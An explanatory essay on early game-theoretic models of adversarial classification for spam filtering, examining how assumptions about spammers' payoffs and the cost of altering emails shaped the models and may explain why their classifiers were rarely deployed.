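# Assumptions about the attacker in early adversarial learning games, and why the resulting classifiers were rarely deployed

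## Classification as a game between a filter and an attacker

An adversarial learning game is a mathematical model with two players. The defender chooses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, and the attacker changes inputs so that the classifier mislabels them. Researchers in machine learning and data mining developed a series of these games between 2004 and about 2012. They considered applications such as intrusion detection and credit card fraud, but their most frequent example was email spam. An email provider runs a filter, and spammers rewrite their messages to get past it.

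Solving such a game gives the defender a classifier that already allows for the attacker's reaction. To solve it, the designer has to specify what the attacker gains, what penalty it incurs for each change to an input, how well it optimizes and what each side knows about the other. These assumptions may be one reason operators rarely deployed the resulting classifiers. The assumptions also matter beyond spam, because adversarial training, the later practice of training neural networks on inputs altered to raise their error, has a similar structure. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, formulates it as minimizing the largest error that an attacker can cause.

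### How a spam filter decides

A spam filter works on features, which are numbers that describe an email. In the simplest scheme, each word in a vocabulary has its own feature, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. A training program sets a weight for each feature, using emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. The filter multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and flags the email if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a classifier is called linear. Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, writes the total as wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features of email x and w is the list of weights.

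Naive Bayes, the standard spam classifier in the early 2000s, also adds up a score for each word in a message. The score is the logarithm of the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, so it is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The sum of the scores, plus a term for the overall share of spam, gives the log-odds that the message is spam. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class.

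Where the threshold should lie depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter flags as spam, and a false negative is a spam email that it lets through. For a provider, a false positive can be much worse, because losing a customer's business correspondence can do serious damage, while a missed spam email uses some storage and processing. In the experiments in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the defender gains 1 for every correct label and loses 1 for every missed spam email, but loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for a false positive, depending on the experiment. These values imply that the filter should flag a message only if the odds of spam are better than 5.5 to 1 when the penalty is 10, and better than 500.5 to 1 when it is 1,000.

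### Why deployment changes the data

Most learning methods assume that the emails a filter receives come from the same distribution as its training emails. Spammers violate that assumption as soon as the filter is deployed. Dalvi and colleagues report that naive Bayes filters worked well at first, until spammers learned to insert innocent words and to break up telltale words with punctuation. Engineers modified the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found new ones.

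Spammers' changes differ from ordinary drift in language, which happens whatever filter the provider runs. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives the example of "hurricane", a word that may be a strong sign of spam in one season's training data and absent from the next. Spammers respond to the filter itself, so a word that it weights heavily disappears from the spam. A defender who only tracks drift therefore learns from the spammer's last move but makes no allowance for the next one. Dalvi and colleagues proposed building that next move into the classifier.

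### The game of Dalvi and colleagues

In their model an email x has a true class y, either + for spam or − for legitimate, and the pair occurs with probability P(x, y). The attacker follows a plan A that turns each email x into A(x). The attacker controls only the spam, so legitimate emails stay as they are. The defender's classifier C then labels the altered email. Three quantities describe what the players care about:

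- U_C(ŷ, y) is the defender's payoff when the classifier outputs ŷ and the true class is y.
- U_A(ŷ, y) is the attacker's payoff in the same event. In the experiments the attacker gains 20 for each spam email that gets through and 0 in all other cases.
- W(x, x′) is the attacker's cost of changing email x into x′. It is the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes, for example 1 for each added word.

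The model also has a price V for each feature that the defender measures, which matters in a field like counter-terrorism but is close to zero for email. Writing E for the expected value, the two players try to maximize

E[U_C] = Σ P(x, y) · [ U_C(C(A(x)), y) − ΣV ]

E[U_A] = Σ P(x, y) · [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

The outer sums run over all possible emails and their classes, and ΣV is summed over the features that the classifier measures. The term C(A(x)), which appears in both lines, is the label that the altered email receives. It depends on both the classifier and the attacker's plan, so neither player can work out the best choice without some idea of what the other will do.

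Dalvi and colleagues avoid this circularity by fixing the order of moves. The defender first trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter on emails that nobody has tampered with. The attacker takes this filter as given and does not expect the defender to adapt. For each spam email the filter would flag, the attacker finds the least costly changes that lower the score to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message would earn.

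Suppose a spam email scores 4 points above the threshold, and each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the score by half a point at a cost of 1. Adding eight words gets the email through, for a cost of 8 and a gain of 20. An email that scores 12 points above the threshold would need 24 added words, which would cost more than the gain of 20, so the spammer leaves it unchanged.

The defender then accounts for the attacker's plan, which changes only one of the probabilities that naive Bayes uses, the probability of seeing a given message x′ if it is spam. The defender recomputes it by adding up the probabilities of all the original spam emails that the attacker would have turned into x′, including x′ itself if the attacker would have sent it unchanged, and applies the usual decision rule. This makes the filter more likely to classify a message as spam if it falls just short of the threshold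 and contains a few innocent words, since a lightly disguised spam email would look like that.

This procedure depends on several assumptions. Both players know all the payoffs and costs, and the attacker also knows the naive Bayes model. The defender assumes that the attacker follows the optimal plan. No one has tampered with the original training set. Changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through a third value. Under these assumptions, the adjusted filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in simulations. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that they had left several cases for later work: players who do not know each other's payoffs, attackers who act suboptimally, several attackers at once, and classifiers other than naive Bayes.

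### Terms from game theory

A player's best response is their optimal action given what the other player does. If a filter gives "free" a high weight, a spammer's best response may be to write "complimentary" instead.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The defender's natural strategy in such a game is minimax, which means choosing the classifier whose worst possible result is the least bad. The game of Dalvi and colleagues is general-sum, which means the players' interests may conflict without being exactly opposed. For example, when the filter flags a legitimate email, the provider loses at least 10 and the spammer gains nothing.

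A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, give the example of malicious software that sends spam from hijacked computers. The defender raises an alarm whenever a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker sends as many as the limit allows, because sending more would set off the alarm and sending fewer would earn less. The defender doesn't lower the limit, because that would flag too many uninfected computers, so neither player changes strategy.

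In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees that choice and responds. Brückner suggests that this describes a security company that releases a new filter at intervals, since spammers can study each release until the next one appears. Brückner considers filtering outgoing mail closer to simultaneous play, for which the Nash equilibrium is the usual solution. A spammer who guesses wrong about an outgoing filter is likely to lose the email account before adjusting.

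Common knowledge is the assumption that each player knows the other's payoffs, costs and options, and knows that the other knows them. For spam, this means the provider knows what a delivered message is worth to the spammer, the spammer knows how heavily the provider weighs a lost legitimate email, and each knows that the other knows this.

### The main models

Globerson and Roweis's model doesn't include an attacker's payoff, and the defender has to assume only that the attacker can delete up to K features of each email by setting their values to zero. The defender prepares for the most harmful deletions. With a linear score these are easy to identify, because they are the K features that contribute most to the correct label. The defender starts from a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the two classes by as wide a margin as it can, and chooses the weights that give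 the smallest loss after the worst deletions. The resulting classifier does not rely heavily on any few words. The model applies equally to features lost without an attacker, for example through a broken camera, and Globerson and Roweis also use it on images with missing pixels.

In the game Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues describe, the attacker moves first by transforming the whole distribution of spam, and the defender retunes the classifier after observing the change. Spam that gets through earns a profit, which shrinks as the message departs further from its original form. In their simplest simulations, an unaltered message is worth a fixed amount k and loses an amount a for every unit of change, down to a minimum of zero. They wanted to forecast where the contest would settle, rather than build a filter that keeps ahead of the spammer, so that a company could judge whether a set of features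 would still be useful in the long run before paying for it.

Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, at the University of Potsdam, developed the most general treatment. In 2009 Brückner and Scheffer, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, studied players who move simultaneously and whose interests need not be opposite: the filter may minimize its error rate while the spammer maximizes revenue. Two years later Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the defender commit first and the attacker see the model. Each player in the 2011 game minimizes a total with two parts:

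Defender: Σ cᵢ · ℓ_D(wᵀx′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_D / 2) · ‖w‖²

Attacker: Σ kᵢ · ℓ_A(wᵀx′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_A / 2n) · Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the feature list of the i-th of n training emails, x′ᵢ is the attacker's altered version and yᵢ is the true class. The functions ℓ_D and ℓ_A measure how bad a score is for each player, and the factors cᵢ and kᵢ let some emails count for more than others. The defender's second term discourages large weights, a common guard against fitting the training data too closely. The attacker's second term penalizes changes to the emails and grows with the square of the distance between the old and new features. The constants ρ_D and ρ_A set the balance between each player's two terms. Because ℓ_D and ℓ_A can differ, the designer can describe a spammer who pursues profit and has no interest in harming the provider as such.

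Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, returned to a game in which both players move simultaneously. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician, had found a flaw in the 2009 proof that such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, and the three derived new conditions. Uniqueness matters because if a game has two equilibria and each player aims for a different one, both can end up arbitrarily badly off.

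| Model | Who moves first | Are interests opposed? | What the defender must know | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Defender, with an ordinary filter; the attacker responds, then the defender adapts | In part (general-sum) | The attacker's payoffs and the cost of every feature change | Naive Bayes |
| Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | Defender; the worst deletions follow | Fully (worst case) | K, the largest number of deleted features per email | Linear support vector machine |
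| Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, 2010 | Attacker | In part; zero-sum as a special case | The attacker's profit function and possible transformations | Mainly Bayesian; other types possible |
| Brückner and Scheffer, 2009 | Neither | In part; one variant has opposed losses | The attacker's losses, change costs and permitted changes | Linear model |
| Brückner and Scheffer, 2011 | Defender | In part; worst case as a special case | The attacker's losses and change costs | Linear in the chosen features |
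| Brückner and colleagues, 2012 | Neither | In part | The attacker's losses, change costs and options | Logistic regression and support vector machine, adapted to the game |

### The objections

Critics of these games, and in several cases the designers themselves, have given reasons to doubt them:

- The payoff function may misdescribe the attacker. Brückner and Scheffer consider the worst-case assumption too pessimistic for an attacker who is after profit, but a general-sum game requires the defender to put a figure on that profit.
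- The cost function may fail to capture what it takes to rewrite a spam email that still sells something. Vorobeychik calls the cost functions in common use "highly stylized".
- Spammers may not find or play the best response. Dalvi and colleagues themselves described the assumption of optimal play as "highly unrealistic" in their setting.
- Common knowledge may be out of reach. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that attackers in security try to conceal exactly the information that the games take for granted.
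- The classifiers may be too simple and the games too hard to compute. Designers kept largely to linear models, and even then needed further restrictions to find a solution.
- The tests may have been too kind. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, ran their filter against a simulated spammer who behaved as the filter's design assumed.
- Operators may have had reasons that have little to do with any model of the attacker, such as the blocklists and other defences they already ran.

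## What the attacker gains: the payoff function

A profit-seeking attacker changes an input only if the change earns more than it costs, so a defender who wants to predict the changes has to know what the attacker earns. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer's gain from getting past the filter is the payoff from a delivered email minus the payoff from a caught one. If a delivered email earns 10 and a caught one costs the spammer 10, perhaps because the provider closes the sending account, getting past the filter is worth 20.

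### A worked example

Suppose a spam email scores 6 points above the threshold. Each innocent word that the spammer adds lowers the score by 0.5 and costs 1, so the spammer needs 12 words. Adding them is worthwhile if the gain is 20, but not if it is 10, because the total cost is 12. Only the ratio of gain to cost matters, since doubling both would leave the decision unchanged. A gain of 20 justifies lowering the score by up to 10 points, and a gain of 10 by up to 5. A defender who mistakes one gain for the other will wrongly predict whether the spammer disguises any email that scores between 5 and 10 points above the threshold.

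If the true gain is 20 and the defender assumes 10, the spammer adds the 12 words and the email arrives with a score at the threshold. When the adjusted filter of Dalvi and colleagues calculates the probability that this message is disguised spam, it leaves out every original message that needed 10 or more added words, including the true one. The filter therefore underestimates the probability of spam and may deliver the message.

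Now suppose the true gain is 10 and the defender assumes 20. The filter becomes too likely to block legitimate messages that score just below the threshold, because it allows for disguised spam that nobody sends. It also misses some spam. The spammer sends the 6-point email unchanged, since disguising it would cost more than it earns, but the defender has assumed that a spammer would always disguise such an email. The filter therefore assigns zero probability to spam arriving in this form and delivers an email that plain naive Bayes would have caught.

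This rule did no harm in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues because their simulated spammer disguised every email that was worth disguising, so an undisguised email with a high score was almost certainly legitimate. The rule's reliability depends on how accurate the assumed gain is.

### The values that designers chose

Dalvi and colleagues set the spammer's gain at 20, which lets the spammer add or replace up to 20 words, or add up to 200 characters in a version that subtracts 0.1 from the payoff per character. They did not base the figure on data about spammers' earnings, and thought it plausible that each player could make a "rough guess" of the other's parameters.

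They varied the defender's penalty for a false positive but kept the spammer's gain fixed. In one of their two datasets, which had 481 spam emails, that gain was large enough for the word-adding spammer to get all of them past naive Bayes. The experiment therefore did not test gains at which only some emails are worth disguising, where the size of the gain decides the outcome.

In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 game, the ratio of gain to cost depends on the attacker's weights kᵢ and on ρ_A, the constant in the penalty for changing emails. They did not know how much each email was worth to its sender. In their experiments they therefore gave every email the same weight, 1/n, for both players, so an advertisement for pills counted as much as an attempt to steal a bank password.

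That leaves ρ_A to set the balance. Brückner and Scheffer chose their constants by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping those that worked best on held-out parts of the training data. This finds a value that suits past email but doesn't estimate what spammers earn. The value has a large effect on their simulated sender, which added or deleted about 32 words per spam email when ρ_A was 4 and fewer than 2 when it was 1,024.

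The shape of the payoff matters as well as its size. Dalvi and colleagues used an all-or-nothing payoff. Brückner and Scheffer used smooth functions, partly because these make the game easier to solve. In one version the attacker's loss is simply the email's score, ℓ_A(z) = z. With equal weights, the attacker's best response to a filter with weights w is then

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − (1/ρ_A) · w

This shifts every email by the same amount, including emails that would have got through anyway and emails that stay far above the threshold even after the change. In another version the loss is logistic, ℓ_A(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), and the best response becomes

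x′ᵢ = xᵢ − (1/ρ_A) · w / (1 + e^(−z′ᵢ))

where z′ᵢ is the score of the altered email. Here emails with very low scores hardly change, while those with very high scores change most. A spammer who earns money only from delivered emails would do the opposite with a hopeless one and leave it alone, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues. All three payoff functions describe a spammer who wants low scores, but they predict different changes to the same email.

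### One player for all senders

Brückner and Scheffer merged everyone who sends email, honest or abusive, into a single player because they wanted to study the contest between the recipient and the senders, not the competition among senders. They justified the logistic loss on the grounds that honest senders, like spammers, lose something when a filter blocks their email.

The merger implies that honest senders also rewrite their emails to get past the filter, which they mostly don't do. Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge this, with newsletters as a possible exception. In their simulation, with the logistic loss and ρ_A at 16, the sender made about 0.6 word changes per honest email and 21.5 per spam email. The model was roughly right on this point because honest emails usually have low scores already, so their senders have little to gain from changing them.

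The linear loss does not have this property. Under it, the merged player lowers the scores of honest email as much as those of spam. A support vector machine therefore requires a margin of 1 + κ between spam and the threshold but only 1 − κ for honest email, where κ = ‖w‖²/ρ_A if all weights are equal. If honest senders change nothing, their email has less room than the designer intended, which makes false positives more likely.

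Merging spammers with each other causes a different problem. Suppose one spammer gains 10 per delivered email, another gains 20, and the merged player is assigned the average, 15. In the worked example, the model then predicts that both will pay 12 to disguise the email, but the spammer who gains only 10 will send it unchanged. The weights kᵢ could represent this difference only if the defender knew which emails came from which kind of spammer and what each kind earned.

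### The dispute over zero-sum models

A designer who assumes a zero-sum game doesn't need to estimate the attacker's payoff, because the defender's losses determine it. In Brückner and Scheffer's game, this means setting ℓ_A = −ℓ_D and kᵢ = cᵢ.

The designer still has to limit the attacker, who could otherwise turn any spam email into a copy of a legitimate one. Globerson and Roweis do this with K, a cap on the number of features the attacker can delete, much like the 20-word budget in Dalvi and colleagues' game. So under the zero-sum assumption, the designer doesn't have to guess the spammer's income but does have to guess how much of each email the spammer will change.

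Brückner and Scheffer object that the zero-sum assumption also gets the attacker's motive wrong. A fraudster wants to make as much money as possible from stolen account details, which is not the opposite of the provider's aim to catch nearly all spam while flagging almost no honest email. An attacker who only wanted to harm the provider would be satisfied to get an email past the filter without its sales pitch, but that email would be useless to a spammer. A defender who prepares for an attacker bent only on harm gives up performance to guard against attacks that a profit-seeker would never make.

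A worst-case guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants. Let L(w, x′) be the defender's loss when the filter has weights w and the attacker sends x′. The minimax filter w* has the smallest possible worst-case loss, V, so L(w*, x′) ≤ V for every x′ within the attacker's limit. A profit-seeking spammer has to choose one of these x′, so a defender using w* never loses more than V.

The minimax guarantee can mean larger losses against some attackers. Suppose filter A loses 8 against a profit-seeker and 10 against a saboteur, while filter B loses 3 and 15. Minimax selects A because its worst loss is smaller. A provider that is sure it faces a profit-seeker should choose B, which loses 5 less than A, but if the attacker is a saboteur, B loses 5 more. The better choice depends on how confident the provider is about the attacker's payoff. The guarantee also does not hold if the attacker can make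 changes that the designer did not include.

General-sum solutions offer less protection against such a mistake. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the defender plays a Nash equilibrium and the attacker deviates from it, both can do arbitrarily badly. They recommend their Stackelberg solution over the worst-case one when the defender can assume that the attacker rationally minimizes a cost function, but the defender also has to know that function. In their tests on real email, the worst-case version did less well than the two general-sum versions. This supports their objection, although those spammers were not responding to their filters.

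Zero-sum and general-sum games can also be closer than the dispute suggests. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, likewise call the worst-case assumption too pessimistic. In their game, the attacker receives a reward that depends on the chosen attack, whether or not the defender detects it, and loses a fixed amount if detected. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for false alarms, which makes the game general-sum. They nevertheless found it strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

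False positives depend only on the classifier, so adding their cost to the attacker's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's behavior. The payoffs in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues have the same structure if both players move simultaneously. Each missed spam email lowers the defender's payoff by 2 and raises the spammer's by 20, always in the same proportion. False positives depend only on the filter, and the cost of adding words depends only on the spammer. An attacker in a general-sum game may therefore behave no differently from a saboteur with the same costs.

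A spammer differs meaningfully from a saboteur when the spammer and the email provider value the same missed email differently. For example, a bulky email may take up more of the provider's storage, while a short one sells more pills. Brückner and Scheffer's model allows for this by giving the two sides separate weights, but their experiments used equal weights, so only the loss functions distinguished the spammer from a saboteur.

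The defender still has to know the attacker's payoff when the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender's best strategy is to choose at random among a few classifiers, and building them requires knowing the attacker's rewards because each one flags behaviour whose reward exceeds some threshold.

### Can anyone measure the payoff?

A complete payoff has several parts. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, set them out for attacks on image classifiers. They object that most research on such attacks ignores what attacking costs and whether it is worthwhile. In their model a successful attack earns R₊, a failed one costs R₋ and each attempt costs O. If a share s of attempts succeeds, the expected payoff per attempt is

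s · R₊ − (1 − s) · R₋ − O

An attack is worthwhile only if its probability of success, s, is greater than (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋), where R₊ is the gain from success, R₋ is the loss from failure and O is the cost per attempt. If R₊ is 20, R₋ is 5 and O is 1, the attacker needs to succeed more than 24% of the time. The attacker also bears initial costs, such as studying the target, before making any attempt.

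For spam, researchers measured some of these quantities. The most direct attempt was *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. Storm's operators sent instructions to the spamming computers through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and rewrote some of the instructions so that links in the spam led to websites the team controlled. One was a near-exact copy of an online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but received an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each such attempt as a sale.

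Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, they followed almost 350 million pharmacy emails. These produced 28 sales, which would have brought in $2,731.88. The table divides this revenue by the number of emails or people remaining at each stage.

| Stage | Number | Revenue per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | $0.000008 |
| Emails accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | $0.00003 |
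| Emails that reached an inbox | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | $0.26 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | $98 |

Dalvi and colleagues' model depends on the unknown row, since its gain of 20 is for a spam email that gets past the filter. Kanich and colleagues could not estimate that row because they did not know which filters the recipients used. They had test accounts at a few providers, and in the Gmail accounts about 0.007% of the pharmacy spam reached the inbox. If that rate held everywhere, only about 24,000 emails would have reached an inbox, and each would have been worth about 11 or 12 cents. If instead every email that a server accepted had reached an inbox, each would have been worth about three thousandths of a cent. The first figure is about 3,500 times the second. It is implausible, because it would mean that nearly half of the people who got the email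 in their inbox visited the site, but the data don't show where between the two the true figure lies.

The study also shows how inaccurate a rough guess can be. Kanich and colleagues cite an IBM security specialist's widely quoted claim that Storm's spam was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day". They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, and scaled their results up to roughly $7,000 a day for the whole pharmacy campaign. Storm had other campaigns, but the claimed figure is still more than a hundred times their estimate. In the worked example, a twofold error was enough to make the filter fail.

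Two senders could have different payoffs from the same product and the same emails. Kanich and colleagues cite a market price of just under $80 for sending a million spam emails. Someone who hired a botnet at that price would have spent more than $25,000 on this campaign, about nine times its revenue. Since the spam kept coming, the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves and so did not pay the market price.

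In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced where the money from spam goes. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites and sorted those selling drugs, software and imitation luxury goods into 45 sales organizations. They then attempted 120 purchases to find out who handled the payments and shipped the goods, and 56 went through. Three banks processed the payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in this spam.

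The spammer's commission is the useful figure for a designer. Levchenko and colleagues report that spammers typically sold on behalf of an online store and kept 30–50% of each sale. On those terms, a spammer would have earned between about $820 and $1,370 from the sales that Kanich and colleagues recorded. Levchenko and colleagues did not measure income per email, but they do show that the gain depends on decisions made outside the filter, because a delivered advertisement earns nothing if no bank will process the payment.

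The payoff also depends on the kind of spam. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards designed to infect the recipient's computer. Of about 84 million such emails, 316 led someone to run the researchers' harmless substitute program. Levchenko and colleagues give a market price of about $200 per thousand hijacked computers in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. At the Western price, the postcards would have earned about 76 cents per million emails, roughly a tenth of what the pharmacy campaign earned per million. The prices are from a few years later, and an infected computer may be worth more than its market price to the botnet's operators, but the comparison shows that a single payoff figure is a poor fit even for one botnet.

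Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, used research by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations to estimate the worldwide revenue of spammers and their merchants at about $200 million a year. They put the cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of 120 billion spam emails a day in 2008, which would put the revenue at about $5 per million emails. That is close to the $8 per million in the Storm study, though the two results are not independent if they rest on the same kind of infiltration data.

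The hundredfold gap between cost and revenue does not quite settle the zero-sum dispute in Brückner and Scheffer's favour, even though it shows that spammers do not gain what others lose. If every missed email cost the public a hundred times what it earned the spammer, both sides would still rank the outcomes in opposite order, and the zero-sum solution could still hold. To show that it fails, one would need to know how the ratio varies from email to email, which cannot be worked out from an industry total.

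Dalvi and colleagues had none of these studies in 2004. By 2011 a designer could have used them to rule out wild guesses about the attacker's gain, but Kanich and colleagues had explicitly warned against applying their rates in any other context. Without a known figure for the gain, a provider had good reason to distrust a filter built around a single value. The provider could still have trained filters for a range of gains and compared the results, or put a probability distribution over the gain, as later researchers did.

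The ratio also depends on how much work it takes to change each email. Storm's computers generated their emails from shared templates, so its operators could change millions of messages by rewriting one template. At the rate Kanich and colleagues measured, 10 million copies would bring in about $79 in sales. A spammer would compare that sum, rather than the value of a single email, with the work of rewriting the template.

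## What it costs the attacker to change an input

Rewriting a spam template takes work, and the spammer loses sales if the new version persuades fewer readers. Adversarial learning games combine both in a single cost function. A defender who gets this function wrong prepares for the wrong emails, even if they estimate the spammer's gain correctly.

### The main cost functions

Dalvi and colleagues tried three cost functions in their experiments:

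- Adding a word costs 1. The spammer can't remove anything, because the original text contains the sales pitch.
- Adding a word costs 0.1 per character, as if the spammer paid for every bit sent. Removal is again impossible.
- Replacing a word with a synonym costs 1. The synonyms come from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and the spammer can make no other changes.

The results depended on how the spammer disguised the emails. With a false-positive penalty of 10, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam emails in one dataset when none were disguised. When the spammer added words, plain naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adjusted filter missed 93. When the spammer used synonyms, plain naive Bayes missed 408 and the adjusted filter missed 164.

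Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proposed a more flexible form. They start from the email xᴬ that the spammer would send if there were no filter, and add up the changes to its features:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᴬᵢ|

The weight aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. In a simpler version, every weight is 1, so the cost is the number of words the spammer adds or removes. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that the simpler version is less expressive, but it allowed them to prove that a spammer can use a manageable number of test messages to find a low-cost disguise for an email.

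Brückner and colleagues kept the squared-distance penalty of the 2011 game. If the spammer can only add or remove whole words, half the squared distance equals half the number of changed words. But their model also allows fractional changes, and then a squared-distance cost and a per-word cost predict different behaviour.

Suppose an email scores 2 points above the threshold and contains "free", with a weight of 2, and "offer", with a weight of 1. If cost is linear and both words are equally costly to change, the attacker minimizes cost by deleting "free" and keeping "offer". Lowd and Meek use this property in their algorithm: when features can take any value, the attacker needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If cost is instead half the squared distance, the attacker minimizes it by lowering "free" by 0.8 and "offer" by 0.4, which costs 0.4, compared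 with 0.5 for deleting "free". Several small changes then cost less than one large one, so the predicted attacker changes every word with a nonzero weight.

### Misspellings and product names

A spammer who writes "disc0unt" instead of "discount" changes one character, and readers will still understand the message. But if the filter has a feature for each spelling, two features change, just as they would if the spammer had replaced "discount" with an unrelated word. If an email has 50 different words and the spammer misspells all of them, 100 features change and the two versions share no words, although a patient reader could still follow the new one.

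Deleting the name of the product has the opposite problem. Only one feature changes, but the email may no longer sell anything.

| Cost function | "discount" becomes "disc0unt" | Product name deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per added word | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.1 per added character | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 per synonym | Impossible | Impossible |
| Weighted changes, all weights 1 | 2 | 1 |
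| Weighted changes, separate weights | The weights of both spellings | The weight of the name |
| Half the squared distance, before multiplying by ρ_A | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal weights or squared distance, the misspelling costs twice as much as the deletion, when it should cost less. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer can't delete the product name, which is realistic, but only because the spammer can't delete anything. The same rule prevents the spammer from misspelling words or breaking them up with punctuation, though their paper gives the latter as a reason for studying the problem.

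Lowd and Meek saw the difficulty with product names and suggested giving them a larger weight than most other words. This works for a single email if someone knows what it sells. For a whole mailbox, the designer would need different weights for different emails, since the word "watch" is essential to an advertisement for watches and irrelevant to one for pills. A sum of weights also can't represent words that can stand in for each other. If an email gives both the brand name and the generic name of a drug, deleting either does little harm but deleting both ruins the message. The formula can only score deleting both as the sum of the two separate deletions.

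### Changes in feature space and changes to real emails

All these functions measure changes in feature space, the numerical representation the filter works on, but a spammer has to send an actual email. A change is a realizable attack only if some working email has the new features. Its real cost is whatever it takes to write that email, plus any sales the email loses.

Lowd and Meek called it an idealization to assume that the attacker can construct any feature list and knows what each list costs. They noted that the attacker can guess the features in many fields, but that in others it may be hard to work out how an object translates into features. They set this problem aside because it varies by application.

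In the 2012 game of Brückner and colleagues, each altered email is a weighted combination of the training emails, so it can contain 20% of the word "free", as in the example above. They pointed out that a sender must still find a real input that matches such a combination, which can itself be a difficult optimization problem. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, object that Brückner and Scheffer's methods need unrestricted feature values, whereas spam filters typically record only whether a word is present.

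Fractional changes make the modelled attacker stronger than a real spammer, because they cost less than whole-word changes that lower the score equally, but setting the cost of misspellings too high makes it weaker. A designer who sees only the feature lists can't tell which effect is larger.

### Swapping one feature for another

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik tried to correct the cost function. They argued that distance-based costs don't account for an attacker's ability to achieve the same end with a different feature. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", and a malicious Unix script can copy a file with either "cp" or "cat".

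For each feature i they define a class Fᵢ of features that can stand in for it, such as synonyms or words that differ by a few letters. The cost of turning the ideal email xᴬ into x′ is then

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ min aᵢ · |x′ⱼ − xᴬᵢ|

where the minimum runs over those features j in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed. If there are none, the term is zero.

Suppose "money" and "cash" form a class, both have a weight of 1, and the ideal email contains only "money". If the spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the term for "money" compares its old value, 1, with the new value of "cash", also 1, so the term is zero. The term for "cash" is also zero, so the total cost of the swap is zero. Under Lowd and Meek's formula, it would be 2. Deleting "money" without a replacement still has a cost of 1, as does adding "cash" while keeping "money".

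Li and Vorobeychik simulated spammers who swapped letters in emails from the Enron corpus, a public collection from the energy company. Getting past the filter had a much lower cost under the new cost function than under Lowd and Meek's, and the difference grew with the size of the classes. A defender who assumes distance-based costs will therefore expect many spammers to give up when they could easily continue.

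They then studied feature selection, the common practice of keeping only the most informative features so that a classifier does not fit the quirks of its training data. They ranked words by how much their frequency differed between spam and legitimate mail, then trained naive Bayes, two kinds of support vector machine and a neural network on the highest-ranked words, varying the number from 5 to 1,000. They used 3,172 Enron emails for training and 2,000 for testing. A simulated attacker with a limited budget then disguised the spam in the test set.

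Without an attacker, the error typically stopped falling after a certain number of features. Adding an attacker raised the number of features that worked best, whichever cost function the attacker had. When much of the mail was malicious, disguised spam could account for most of the error. Substitution could make the problem worse. In tests that Li and Vorobeychik reported in 2018, the error rose further as they let spammers change up to two, three and then four letters per word.

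When a filter's designer drops a feature, the filter no longer counts it if an attacker substitutes it for another. Suppose "money" has a weight of 2 and "cash" a weight of 1.5. If the filter uses both, swapping "money" for "cash" lowers the score by 0.5. If the designer has dropped "cash" because it added little to accuracy on the training data, the same swap lowers the score by 2. Dropping such features is standard practice for making a classifier reliable on ordinary data, but it can make the classifier easier to evade.

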